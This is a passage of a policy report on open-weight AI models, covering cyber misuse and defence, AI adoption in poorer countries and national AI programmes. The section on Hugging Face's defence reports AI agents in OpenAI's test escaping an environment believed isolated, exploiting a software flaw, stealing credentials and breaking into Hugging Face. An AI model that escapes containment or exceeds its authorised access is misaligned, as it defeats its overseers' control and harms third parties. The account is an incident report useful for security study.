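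The House committees' report on Chinese models has an annex on Zhipu (Z.ai) and the Cyberspace Force of China's People's Liberation Army. Zhipu is also on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so American companies need a licence to export certain goods to it. But the Cyberspace Force would not need Zhipu's models to be public in order to use them, because a Chinese developer can give its weights to the Chinese military privately, before anyone else has them.

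Foreign open-weight models could have helped China's military more when American companies published the strongest ones, as Meta did in 2024. The strongest are now mostly Chinese, so public releases probably do little for China's forces. A link between Zhipu and the military would matter more to a foreign government deciding whether to trust GLM-5.3 with its records.

Public weights could matter more to states that can't train strong models and can't easily open accounts with American companies. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* describes Russia's AI infrastructure as dependent on the grey market, and North Korea's as illicit or aided by Russia. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in May that hackers linked to North Korea had stolen billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025, and that they were using AI to deceive people on an industrial scale. But this kind of deception doesn't require a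 frontier model, and many hosted services can write a convincing message, so the thefts are weak evidence that open weights gave North Korea something it could not get elsewhere.

### Hugging Face's defence

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model was against an attack by closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. OpenAI later reported that the agents had found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, the public model library. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

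According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of the company's servers. They collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in. Staff then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse.

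The staff first tried hosted frontier models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier, and ran it on their own hardware, which kept the attack data and the credentials in the logs inside the company. They reconstructed what had happened in hours, when such work would usually take days.

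Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis of the break-in, but some accounts give the model more credit. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), for example, writes that Hugging Face also used it to detect the break-in. Without GLM-5.2, the staff could probably have used an older open-weight model or worked more slowly by hand. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, though it says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted ones.

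It recommends choosing and testing a model that can run on one's own hardware before an attack happens. This applies particularly to governments that depend on American providers. When Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June, officials who relied on them would have had to respond to an attack with another hosted model or one they could run themselves.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

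Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch this was overstated. A ransomware gang, which locks an organisation's data and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

The Korean hacks support Papadatos's argument. ARTEX is open source, so the banks could have used it to test their own employee and broker systems before an attacker did. SQL injection is also an old technique, and finding the flaws it exploits doesn't take a frontier model. Rules separating banks' internal networks from outside services had limited the banks' use of AI for security, and since June regulators had been discussing whether to relax those rules. A bank could run a downloaded model inside a separated network, but its staff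 would still need to think of testing the employee and broker systems.

Delangue's argument is stronger where attackers keep exploiting the same weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on missing updates, default passwords and exposed services, so a defender who fixes these gains protection against many attackers at once. They also cite a March finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December the FBI recommended containing AI attacks automatically and having a person approve payments. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses.

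There is little evidence so far that open weights in particular help defenders. Hugging Face's analysis concerned a single break-in, and the defenders in Project Glasswing found thousands of vulnerabilities with a closed model offered by invitation only. Open-weight models may do more for organisations that were not invited, but their routine successes seldom become news, because a water company that uses GLM-5.2 to find and fix a vulnerability has no incident to report.

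### Misuse that leaves no trace

The malware index Malpedia lists 37 groups under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which gives some idea of how much misuse a company can see when it hosts a model. No company has a similar view of how downloaded models are used, so investigators have to learn about their misuse in other ways.

| Attack | Models or tools reported | How investigators identified them |
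|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic monitored its own service |
| Thai and Afghan governments, 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, Claude Code | Hunt.io found servers with the attackers' logs |
| Korean banks, 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 | The attacker left folders open on the internet |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | DeepSeek, another commercial model | The group's control server exposed its agents' transcripts |

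In the three cases from 2026, investigators could identify the models because the attackers were careless with their servers. CrowdStrike's *Bot Mutiny* (2026) notes that the Vapor Panda server exposed its files only intermittently. More careful attackers are probably missing from the record. A victim's logs may show that an attack was automated but not which model generated the commands. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events to study and still couldn't tell whether its attacker was a hosted model or an open-weight one. The public learned the answer because OpenAI disclosed it.

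CrowdStrike calls the known cases the tip of the iceberg, according to 방 (2026) in *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적*. The company sells security products, so it benefits from alarm, but known cases do undercount attacks. Suppose that providers notice half of all serious attacks that use hosted models, and that investigators identify the model in only one in twenty attacks that use downloaded ones. Ten known cases involving hosted models would then imply 20 attacks, and two known cases involving downloaded models would imply 40.

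If each attack with a downloaded model has the same one-in-twenty chance of being recognised, 20 attacks would all go unrecognised about 36 per cent of the time, and 60 attacks about 5 per cent of the time. An absence of known cases would therefore be some evidence against very widespread misuse but almost none against a few dozen attacks. For example, none of the attacks described here involved an armed group, but a group running a small model on its own computer would be particularly hard to notice.

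People would notice very large harms whichever model was involved, and none of the recorded cases involved a biological weapon or mass casualties. This is reasonable evidence that open-weight models had not caused a visible catastrophe by late 2026. It is much weaker evidence about what the newest models make possible, since GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about three months.

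## Who uses the models and what they gain

Unlike visitors to a company's chatbot, people who use downloaded models can't be counted. Figures on who benefits from AI therefore leave them out, as do records of misuse.

### Counting users

Microsoft, which publishes the broadest estimates, put the share of the world's working-age people who used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code on request) at 18.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. According to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), the share was 28.8 per cent in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 16.2 per cent in the Global South. The United States leads in AI development but ranked only 21st in use, at 33 per cent. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 73.3 per cent according to InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency. IT之家 gives 70.1 per cent, but that was the figure for the previous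 quarter.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes a widening gap in AI use between North and South. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later, but the share of users grew at about the same pace in both groups, by 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South. The North's rate therefore stayed at just under 1.8 times the South's.

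Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains how Microsoft makes the estimates. The company sees visits mainly on Windows computers and scales them up to cover phones, which involves a lot of guesswork where most people go online only by phone. A single visit to any of 19 tools counts as much as daily use. Microsoft has too little data for many countries in sub-Saharan Africa and substitutes a regional average. The 19 tools include the chatbots of DeepSeek and Alibaba, but Microsoft does not count a ministry's use of its own copy of either company's model.

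Other counts show a much larger gap between rich and poor countries:

| Source and date | What it counts | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, second quarter of 2026 | People who visited any of 19 tools at least once | Global North 1.8 times Global South |
| World Bank, May 2025 | Visits to ChatGPT per internet user | High-income countries nearly 50 times low-income ones |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Use of Claude relative to working-age population | Singapore 23 times Nigeria |

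The figure for ChatGPT comes from the World Bank's data page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It is so large partly because it counts visits, so a daily user adds far more than someone who tried ChatGPT once. It also compares the richest countries with the very poorest, while the Global South includes large middle-income countries. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that those countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, produced more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. Low-income countries produced less than 1 per cent. Counting only ChatGPT visits exaggerates the difference because people in some countries prefer other chatbots, but how heavily people use AI clearly varies much more than the number who have tried it.

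Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population in the countries covered. Singapore scored 4.6 on this index in 2025, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) drew on a million conversations from a week in February and found that use had become slightly more concentrated. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 per cent in the previous report. Claude's users may not resemble AI users in general, and they are unusually likely to be programmers.

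Anthropic has also estimated that a country with 1 per cent more income per person uses Claude 0.7 per cent more per person. By that estimate, a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the same data and found that income doesn't explain the differences in use among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. So higher income alone won't necessarily raise a poor country's use.

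### DeepSeek's chatbot and the missing map of downloads

Chinese models have spread furthest where American services are restricted or expensive. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. It also found that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft's coverage of Russia and parts of China is poor, so its figures for those two countries are rough.

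Microsoft credits DeepSeek's published weights, its free chatbot, which requires no credit card, and its promotion with partners such as Huawei. But the figures appear to describe people who visited the chatbot, and DeepSeek could have offered it free without publishing any weights. The figures are therefore good evidence that price and availability matter to users, but weak evidence that openness does.

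Download counts measure openness more directly. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads and American companies' models for just under 16 per cent. Much of the rest was of models published by independent developers, who often adapt the same companies' models.

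These counts show where models come from much better than where people use them, because Hugging Face's public counters don't record the user's country. They also count file requests rather than users. An automated testing system may download the same small model thousands of times, while a hosting company may download a large one once and serve customers in 50 countries. A latecomer state could therefore depend heavily on open-weight models and hardly appear in the statistics.

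### What the cheaper model saves

Cost per finished task is a fairer comparison than price per token, because a cheap model may write more tokens or need more attempts. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 cost about 40 per cent as much per solved task as Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 2 per cent as much as Opus 4.5. The ratios might differ for other tasks, such as translating a leaflet or sorting tax letters.

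Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much customers could save by switching to open models. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, yet customers sent them about 80 per cent of the traffic. If customers had switched whenever a cheaper open model scored at least as well, average prices would have fallen by more than 70 per cent. Extrapolating to the whole market, Nagle and Yue put the savings at about $25 billion in 2025.

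That figure is probably too high. It depends on models with equal benchmark scores being equally useful, but open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Also, OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily, whereas a hospital would have to test the new model and retrain its staff first.

Most of the saving also depends on buying the open model from a busy hosting company. A state that runs its own copy pays for the chips whether or not anyone is using them:

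cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000/(tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use)

A government that downloads a giant open-weight model to save money could easily end up paying more than it would for a closed one. Hyperstack's set-up for Kimi K3 cost $64 an hour and handled 49 requests at once. If each request ran at the six tokens a second that a single user got, the cluster would produce 294 tokens a second. A million tokens would then cost about $60 if the cluster were always full, and about $240 if it were a quarter full. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. A cluster tuned for heavy traffic would be far cheaper than Hyperstack's.

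A clinic or school could run a small model, perhaps a year behind the frontier, on one gaming chip without an internet connection. A chip that costs $2,500 and lasts three years works out at about $2.30 a day, excluding electricity and the rest of the computer.

### Trials in schools, clinics and small businesses

The best evidence that AI helps people in poorer countries comes from trials of closed models. In a randomised trial in Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, as Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That would move a pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile, and is more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Stronger pupils gained most. Google was, however, evaluating its own product.

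A World Bank team found something similar in Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a six-week after-school English programme in which secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot, built on OpenAI's closed GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations. The programme cost about $48 per pupil. Copilot has a free version, so most of that money presumably went on staff, rooms and internet access, and using an open-weight model would not have made the programme much cheaper.

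Both trials tested a complete programme, including the teachers, the equipment and the time pupils spent on it. In Nigeria the comparison pupils had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from six more weeks of English. Because the model was only one part of each programme, the results are easier to apply to open-weight models. Open-weight models long ago overtook GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so a similar programme built on one of them would probably work about as well in English, though it might not in a language with little written material online. A school that hosted its own model would also have to supply the filters and monitoring that Google and Microsoft provide for children.

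In health, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that these clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards, so a benefit to their health remains unproven. Penda also had to coach its staff before they reliably acted on the warnings. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

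Advice from a capable model can also do harm. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues gave randomly selected Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp. On average, it made no clear difference to their results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15 per cent, while struggling owners did about 8 per cent worse. The struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems, which general advice could not solve, and an open-weight model would have had the same difficulty.

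Most of the evidence on farming and public services concerns use. Farmer.Chat, an advice service from the charity Digital Green, ran on OpenAI's closed models and had answered over 300,000 questions from more than 15,000 farmers in four countries by 2024. Those figures show that farmers wanted answers, but not whether their harvests improved. In India, the Jugalbandi chatbot, which explained government benefits to villagers, combined open translation models from the research group AI4Bharat with a closed OpenAI model. The open models handled the Indian languages, the part that most needed local work.

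One of the clearest uses of open weights is in maternal health. Jacaranda Health, which runs a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, adapted Meta's Llama into UlizaLlama, a model that answers questions in Swahili. Its staff could train the model on the kinds of questions mothers send. A trial that gave some mothers UlizaLlama's answers and others a closed model's would show how much the adaptation helps, but such evidence is still scarce for any open-weight model.

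### What still limits use when the model is free

Many people in poorer countries can't use even a free model. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) counts 2.2 billion people still offline, and Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion lack the basics needed to use AI.

Microsoft's figures give a rough idea of how much internet access affects AI use. About 90 per cent of people in the North use the internet, compared with 66 per cent in the South. In the first quarter of 2026, about 31 per cent of the North's internet users and 23 per cent of the South's used AI. If the South had the North's internet access and the same share of its internet users used AI, 21 per cent of its people would use AI instead of 15.4, which would close nearly half the gap. This probably overstates the effect, because people who are still offline tend to be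 poorer and less educated than those online. Microsoft also uses internet access to scale up its estimates, so part of the relationship between internet access and AI use comes from its method.

In the South, 89 per cent of people have access to electricity, but access can mean only a few hours a day. That is enough to charge a phone and ask a hosted chatbot a question, while a server in a district hospital needs power all the time. Relying on hosted models moves the demand for electricity and chips to another country, but it requires a good connection.

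Poor performance in the local language can hold back AI use even in rich countries. On the reading section of South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16 out of 100, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of South Koreans who used AI rose from 26 per cent in early 2025 to 41 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft attributes the rise partly to the models' improved Korean, but also to government policy and a craze for AI-generated cartoon portraits. These were closed American models, so speakers of a widely written language may only need to wait for the next release. Speakers of small languages have less reason to expect a foreign company to collect the recordings and texts that a model needs.

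Skill also takes time to build. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to succeed at their tasks. The difference was still about four percentage points after controlling for the task, the model, the country and other factors. The effect of practice may be smaller than that, because Claude judged which conversations had succeeded and people who got little from it had probably stopped using it. If practice does help, a country whose officials start two years late will get less from the same model for a while, even with no diffusion lag.

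The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments act quickly to close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. The bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that these countries need to adapt AI to local languages and institutions, but don't need to build giant models. It favours "small AI", meaning cheap models that perform particular tasks and run on everyday devices. Small models reduce the need for chips and a good connection, though people still have to collect the local data and check the answers.

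### Which benefits need open weights

A pupil practising English or a farmer asking about a crop disease gets much the same help from a hosted model, whoever holds the weights. Open weights help such users indirectly, because several companies can host the same model and compete on price, but this doesn't require the user's own government to download anything.

An organisation needs a model's weights to host it privately. A health ministry that runs its own model can keep patient files in-house, as Hugging Face did with its attack records. Suppliers of closed models offer a partial alternative by running them in a data centre in the ministry's country, under a contract that limits what the supplier may do with the data, but the ministry then has to trust the supplier and the supplier's government.

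Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune models on their servers, but they decide which models customers may change and how, and can retire the adapted version later. With open weights, a local university can keep improving a model in Wolof or Quechua even if no foreign company sees a market for it. Governments that sponsor national models often give this as a reason.

Users who download an open-weight model gain a copy that its supplier can't withdraw, which no hosted service can offer. When Anthropic's foreign customers lost access in June, an office with a downloaded model could have carried on working. The copy does fall further behind the frontier every month. This matters a great deal for network defence but rarely for questions about antenatal care.

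A government can also combine the two by using a hosted model every day and keeping a tested open-weight one in reserve. Storing the weights costs almost nothing, but the government needs chips to run them if the hosted service stops. For most latecomer states, a smaller model that runs on computers they already own would be a more useful reserve than a copy of Kimi K3.

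## National programmes built on downloaded models and imported chips

Governments that want their own language model are about as likely to adapt an open-weight model as to train one from scratch. In April 2026, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) listed 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including 50 language models. Chavez (2026) reports in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that 40 of the 50 language-model teams had disclosed their method. Of those 40, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight one and 4 did both.

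The teams that adapted a model mostly chose an American one. Some used several, so there were 36 choices in all. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, models from the French company Mistral for 7, Google's Gemma for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's speech transcription model Whisper for 3.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) raises the count to 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-year. Teams were now training about 40 per cent of the national models from scratch. All of those models lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. Most sovereign AI projects build infrastructure such as data centres, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of these, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment,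 although that total includes both announced plans and money already spent.

Demand from national projects doesn't seem to have much influence on what foreign developers publish. Llama was the most popular model among these projects, yet Meta has withheld the weights of its newer Muse Spark model. Meta's reviewers rated the model's chemical and biological capabilities as high-risk before safeguards, and the company judged it unsuitable for open release. Chavez reports that Alibaba is also signalling a more closed approach to Qwen. These are only two companies, but their decisions count against the idea that demand from latecomers keeps developers releasing dangerous models.

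### Gulf chips and their conditions

The UAE and Saudi Arabia plan to import chips on a scale that few other latecomers can match. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UAE has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has agreed a framework with the United States for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans more than $100 billion of investment and 2.2 gigawatts of capacity. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need 5 to 6 gigawatts. At that ratio, the Saudi plan would power about 1.2 million chips and the UAE campus about 2.7 million.

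The systems already running are much smaller. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which the American company Oracle operates, has more than 4,000 Blackwell chips. It serves government offices and regulated industries, and keeps their data inside the emirate. CNAS lists the cloud's budget as $3.54 billion, or almost $900,000 per chip, so most of the money presumably pays for things other than chips. Moonshot AI recommends 64 chips for each copy of Kimi K3, so the cloud could run about 60 copies of the model.

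Saudi Arabia's and the UAE's own models are less impressive than their building plans. As of April, all 50 top-ranked foundation models came from the United States or China. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, an Arabic model, started from Llama. The UAE produced its own Falcon family, but K2 Think, a reasoning model it published in September 2025, started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

To get American chips, the UAE accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia has also aligned itself with American technology rules. Terms like these address the risk that a Chinese company could obtain the chips or use them remotely. They evidently did not prohibit the use of Chinese model weights, because K2 Think, which was built on such weights, appeared only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi.

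Of the national programmes, these two could do the most to spread dangerous capabilities, because they could rent out so much compute. Criminals need only a few chips and can already rent them elsewhere, but a hostile government that wants to train its own strong model has far fewer suppliers, so part of a million-chip campus would be valuable to it. The conditions therefore matter most for the largest customers. Abu Dhabi's cloud poses a smaller risk because its users are mostly public bodies and its operator is an American company directly subject to US law.

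### South Korea's home-trained models

South Korea produced the highest-scoring model outside the United States and China. In June 2025 its government launched a contest for teams to train national models, which aimed to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The target is hard to interpret because a percentage of a test score is a poor measure of how useful a model is.

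The Korean teams work with modest resources. The telecoms company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, the predecessor of the A.X K2 model described earlier, for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips that it had obtained itself. The model uses 33 billion parameters for each token and learned from about 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives:

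6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about an eighth of the compute used for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and a 250th of that used for xAI's Grok 4. State support has since grown from about 768 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second half, for all the teams left in the contest.

In August 2026 the government eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies, although Motif had the best benchmark results of the four remaining teams. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the full scores:

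| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif lost mainly on the users' ratings. The judges gave more weight to practical use than to test scores, which suits a programme meant to build a working public service better than one meant to catch up with the frontier. Upstage is putting its model into the web portal Daum, and SK Telecom had already deployed its own commercially on a large scale.

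*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, tenth in the world. GPT-5.5 had scored 60, and GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, had scored 51. The Korean models therefore probably gave attackers little they didn't already have, even though SK Telecom published A.X K1 under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute it. A model could still have helped attackers if it was better at some narrow skill than its general score suggests.

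Korea's next programme is more ambitious. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on frontier models from March 2027, partly in response to cybersecurity threats. The original contest will continue alongside it. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts the need for both, because companies and public bodies would choose the frontier model if it succeeded. If it succeeded and its developers published the weights, Korea would for the first time add to what attackers can download.

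### Adapting a model for local use

Other countries spend far less and start from public weights. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language or field costs less than $10 million. Ukraine chose Google's Gemma as the base for its national model. Oleksandr Bornyakov, then acting minister of digital transformation, writes in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) that for Ukraine "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". Ukraine has also launched Diia.AI, an assistant that carries out government services, and plans to add it to an app with more than 23 million users.

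In late 2023, Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, became the first national project in the index to use Qwen. The region's main models are now built on a mix of American and Chinese base models, so their builders have experience with both in case one supplier stops publishing its models.

India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. In the first half of 2026 it added four public infrastructure programmes, including one of its largest AI clusters. The government also supports model developers such as Sarvam, whose models are trained on Indian languages and used in health and education. Woodward and Rogoyski describe India's aim as building AI that is useful at home without matching the frontier.

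Even a weak model can be good enough for a narrow job. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino then fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

None of these uses gives an attacker a new capability. A version of Gemma adapted for Ukrainian law is no better at breaking into a network than the original, which anyone can download. Chavez finds that 43 of the 50 language-model projects have released their weights or plan to, but publishing these models gives attackers little they don't already have. The risks, such as accidentally weakened refusals or an assistant's mistakes, fall mainly on the country itself.

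### Whether to adapt, import, pool or build

The Tony Blair Institute advises governments against training national models from scratch. It argues that such models soon become obsolete and that most of AI's economic value will come from using models. It recommends spending public money on people who can adapt any model, on data sets and tests for important sectors, and on shared software tools. A ministry with its own Swahili test questions, for example, can check each new model and switch when a better one appears. This approach depends on developers abroad continuing to publish good models.

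In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht would rather states import the best closed models under long-term agreements between governments and developers. The agreements should guard against higher prices, rationed supply and a complete cut-off. A buyer can avoid higher prices by staying able to switch supplier, and reduce the risk of rationing by using providers in several countries. In case of a complete cut-off, Leicht suggests secure domestic computers for defence work and, as a fallback, a weaker model from a close ally, such as one of Mistral's.

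Leicht wants allies to gain bargaining power by making themselves useful to the American AI industry, for example by hosting data centres or supplying parts that are hard to replace. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht says that countries without frontier models will by default face all of the risks and get few of the benefits. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers such as Germany or Japan can lead in adapting frontier AI to their economies.

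Joining American supply chains may limit a country's other options. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that cooperate on chips, minerals and other parts of the AI supply chain. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter that says signatories can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter seems aimed at a rival Chinese organisation, but its wording could also cover an independent project among allies. It is unclear whether the department sent it.

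Leicht also estimates that a group of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model. Chips and data centres would take $275–300 billion, staff about $65 billion, and payments to keep the support of voters and local industries about $80 billion. South Korea's planned frontier programme has less than 1 per cent of the $500 billion. The group would also depend on the United States for chips and for the AI agents that now write much of a developer's code. Leicht suggests that the group threaten to withhold chipmaking machines if Washington cuts off the chips, but concludes that the project probably won't happen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also proposes a shared frontier project, on the grounds that no mid-sized economy can overcome the American lead alone.

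Leicht rejects a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier. Leicht argues that countries don't need one if the United States lets them buy its best models, and that a weaker model won't protect them if the United States withholds those models. Leicht doesn't account for short interruptions like the one in June, when a fallback a few months behind would have been enough for most offices. Leicht's own advice on importing allows for such a fallback.

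*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for building an AI model at home. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against making steel, because the country had no iron ore and neighbouring Japan had the world's most efficient producer. POSCO built a Korean mill anyway, and by 1985 it was making steel more cheaply than its Japanese rival. The essay argues that a state can create an advantage in AI in the same way. The home-built model would be a fallback for defence and a few highly competitive industries, while access to American models would remain the priority.

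The steel example shows that experts can be wrong about what a country will learn to do. But it is one success, and the essay doesn't say how many similar attempts failed. A steel mill also stays useful for decades, while a model that nobody updates falls behind within months, so a state would have to keep paying for new versions.

Woodward and Rogoyski combine parts of several plans. They propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access, use at least two suppliers from different countries, and store an open model's weights locally with enough chips to run it. Staff would regularly practise switching to this model. A country that spent $200 million on computers, $20 million on adapted models and $50 million a year on testing and skilled staff would spend $420 million over four years, less than a thousandth of the cost of Leicht's allied project. These amounts are within Woodward and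 Rogoyski's rough ranges.

Building on downloaded models and imported chips is the most sensible plan for most latecomers, because it works tolerably well whether or not foreign access lasts. Its main weakness is in network defence, where Woodward and Rogoyski concede that a model behind the frontier does not give defenders parity.

It is also among the plans that add least to the spread of dangerous capabilities, since it adapts models that are already public. Home-built fallbacks are more troubling. *Against Comparative Advantage* calls for national laboratories to "extend the open-source frontier", which means publishing models stronger than any now available to download. An allied frontier project would also have to decide whether to publish its models, on a larger scale. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that publishing such a model would give it to "every terrorist, every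 non-state actor, every rogue nation in the world". Keeping the weights private would avoid this, but spies would still have one more place to steal them from.

### Chinese weights and the lesson of Ethiopia's phones

A state that adopts Chinese weights to escape American control may end up depending on China. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this choice with one Ethiopia faced in 2006, when the Chinese telecoms company ZTE offered it $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network. The offer did not require Ethiopia to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia had awarded large contracts without competition and taken on repayments lasting over a decade. It regained some bargaining power only when it split the next contract between ZTE and another Chinese company, Huawei.

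Sharma acknowledges that model weights, unlike network equipment, don't need the supplier to keep them running once a ministry has downloaded them. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. A ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter isn't locked in to a Chinese supplier, whereas the United States has spent six years removing Chinese equipment from its rural networks and hasn't finished.

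Sharma expects the dependence to come from what surrounds the model. What Malaysia called sovereign AI when it launched the system in 2025 was DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. If a country's engineers know only one company's tools, it has to retrain the engineers as well as the model to change supplier.

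National programmes also depend on developers continuing to release new weights, and Beijing is considering controls on its developers' most advanced ones. American models carry the same risk, as Llama's users found after Meta's decision on Muse Spark. Chinese weights also raise concerns about political bias and about hidden behaviours that testers might miss, and running a model on one's own computers doesn't remove either problem.

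So far, national programmes depend more on American weights than Chinese ones. CNAS found Chinese bases in only six countries by mid-2026, while three-fifths of the foreign bases were American. The Tony Blair Institute put Chinese models' share of new open-model adoption at 50 to 60 per cent early in 2026, so the wider market may be ahead of governments in adopting them. Sharma's comparison is therefore a warning about where adoption could lead, and it would become more accurate if countries stopped mixing suppliers. Governments can make it easier to switch models by keeping their own training examples and test questions, which they can reuse with any base model.

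## How earlier technologies reached latecomers

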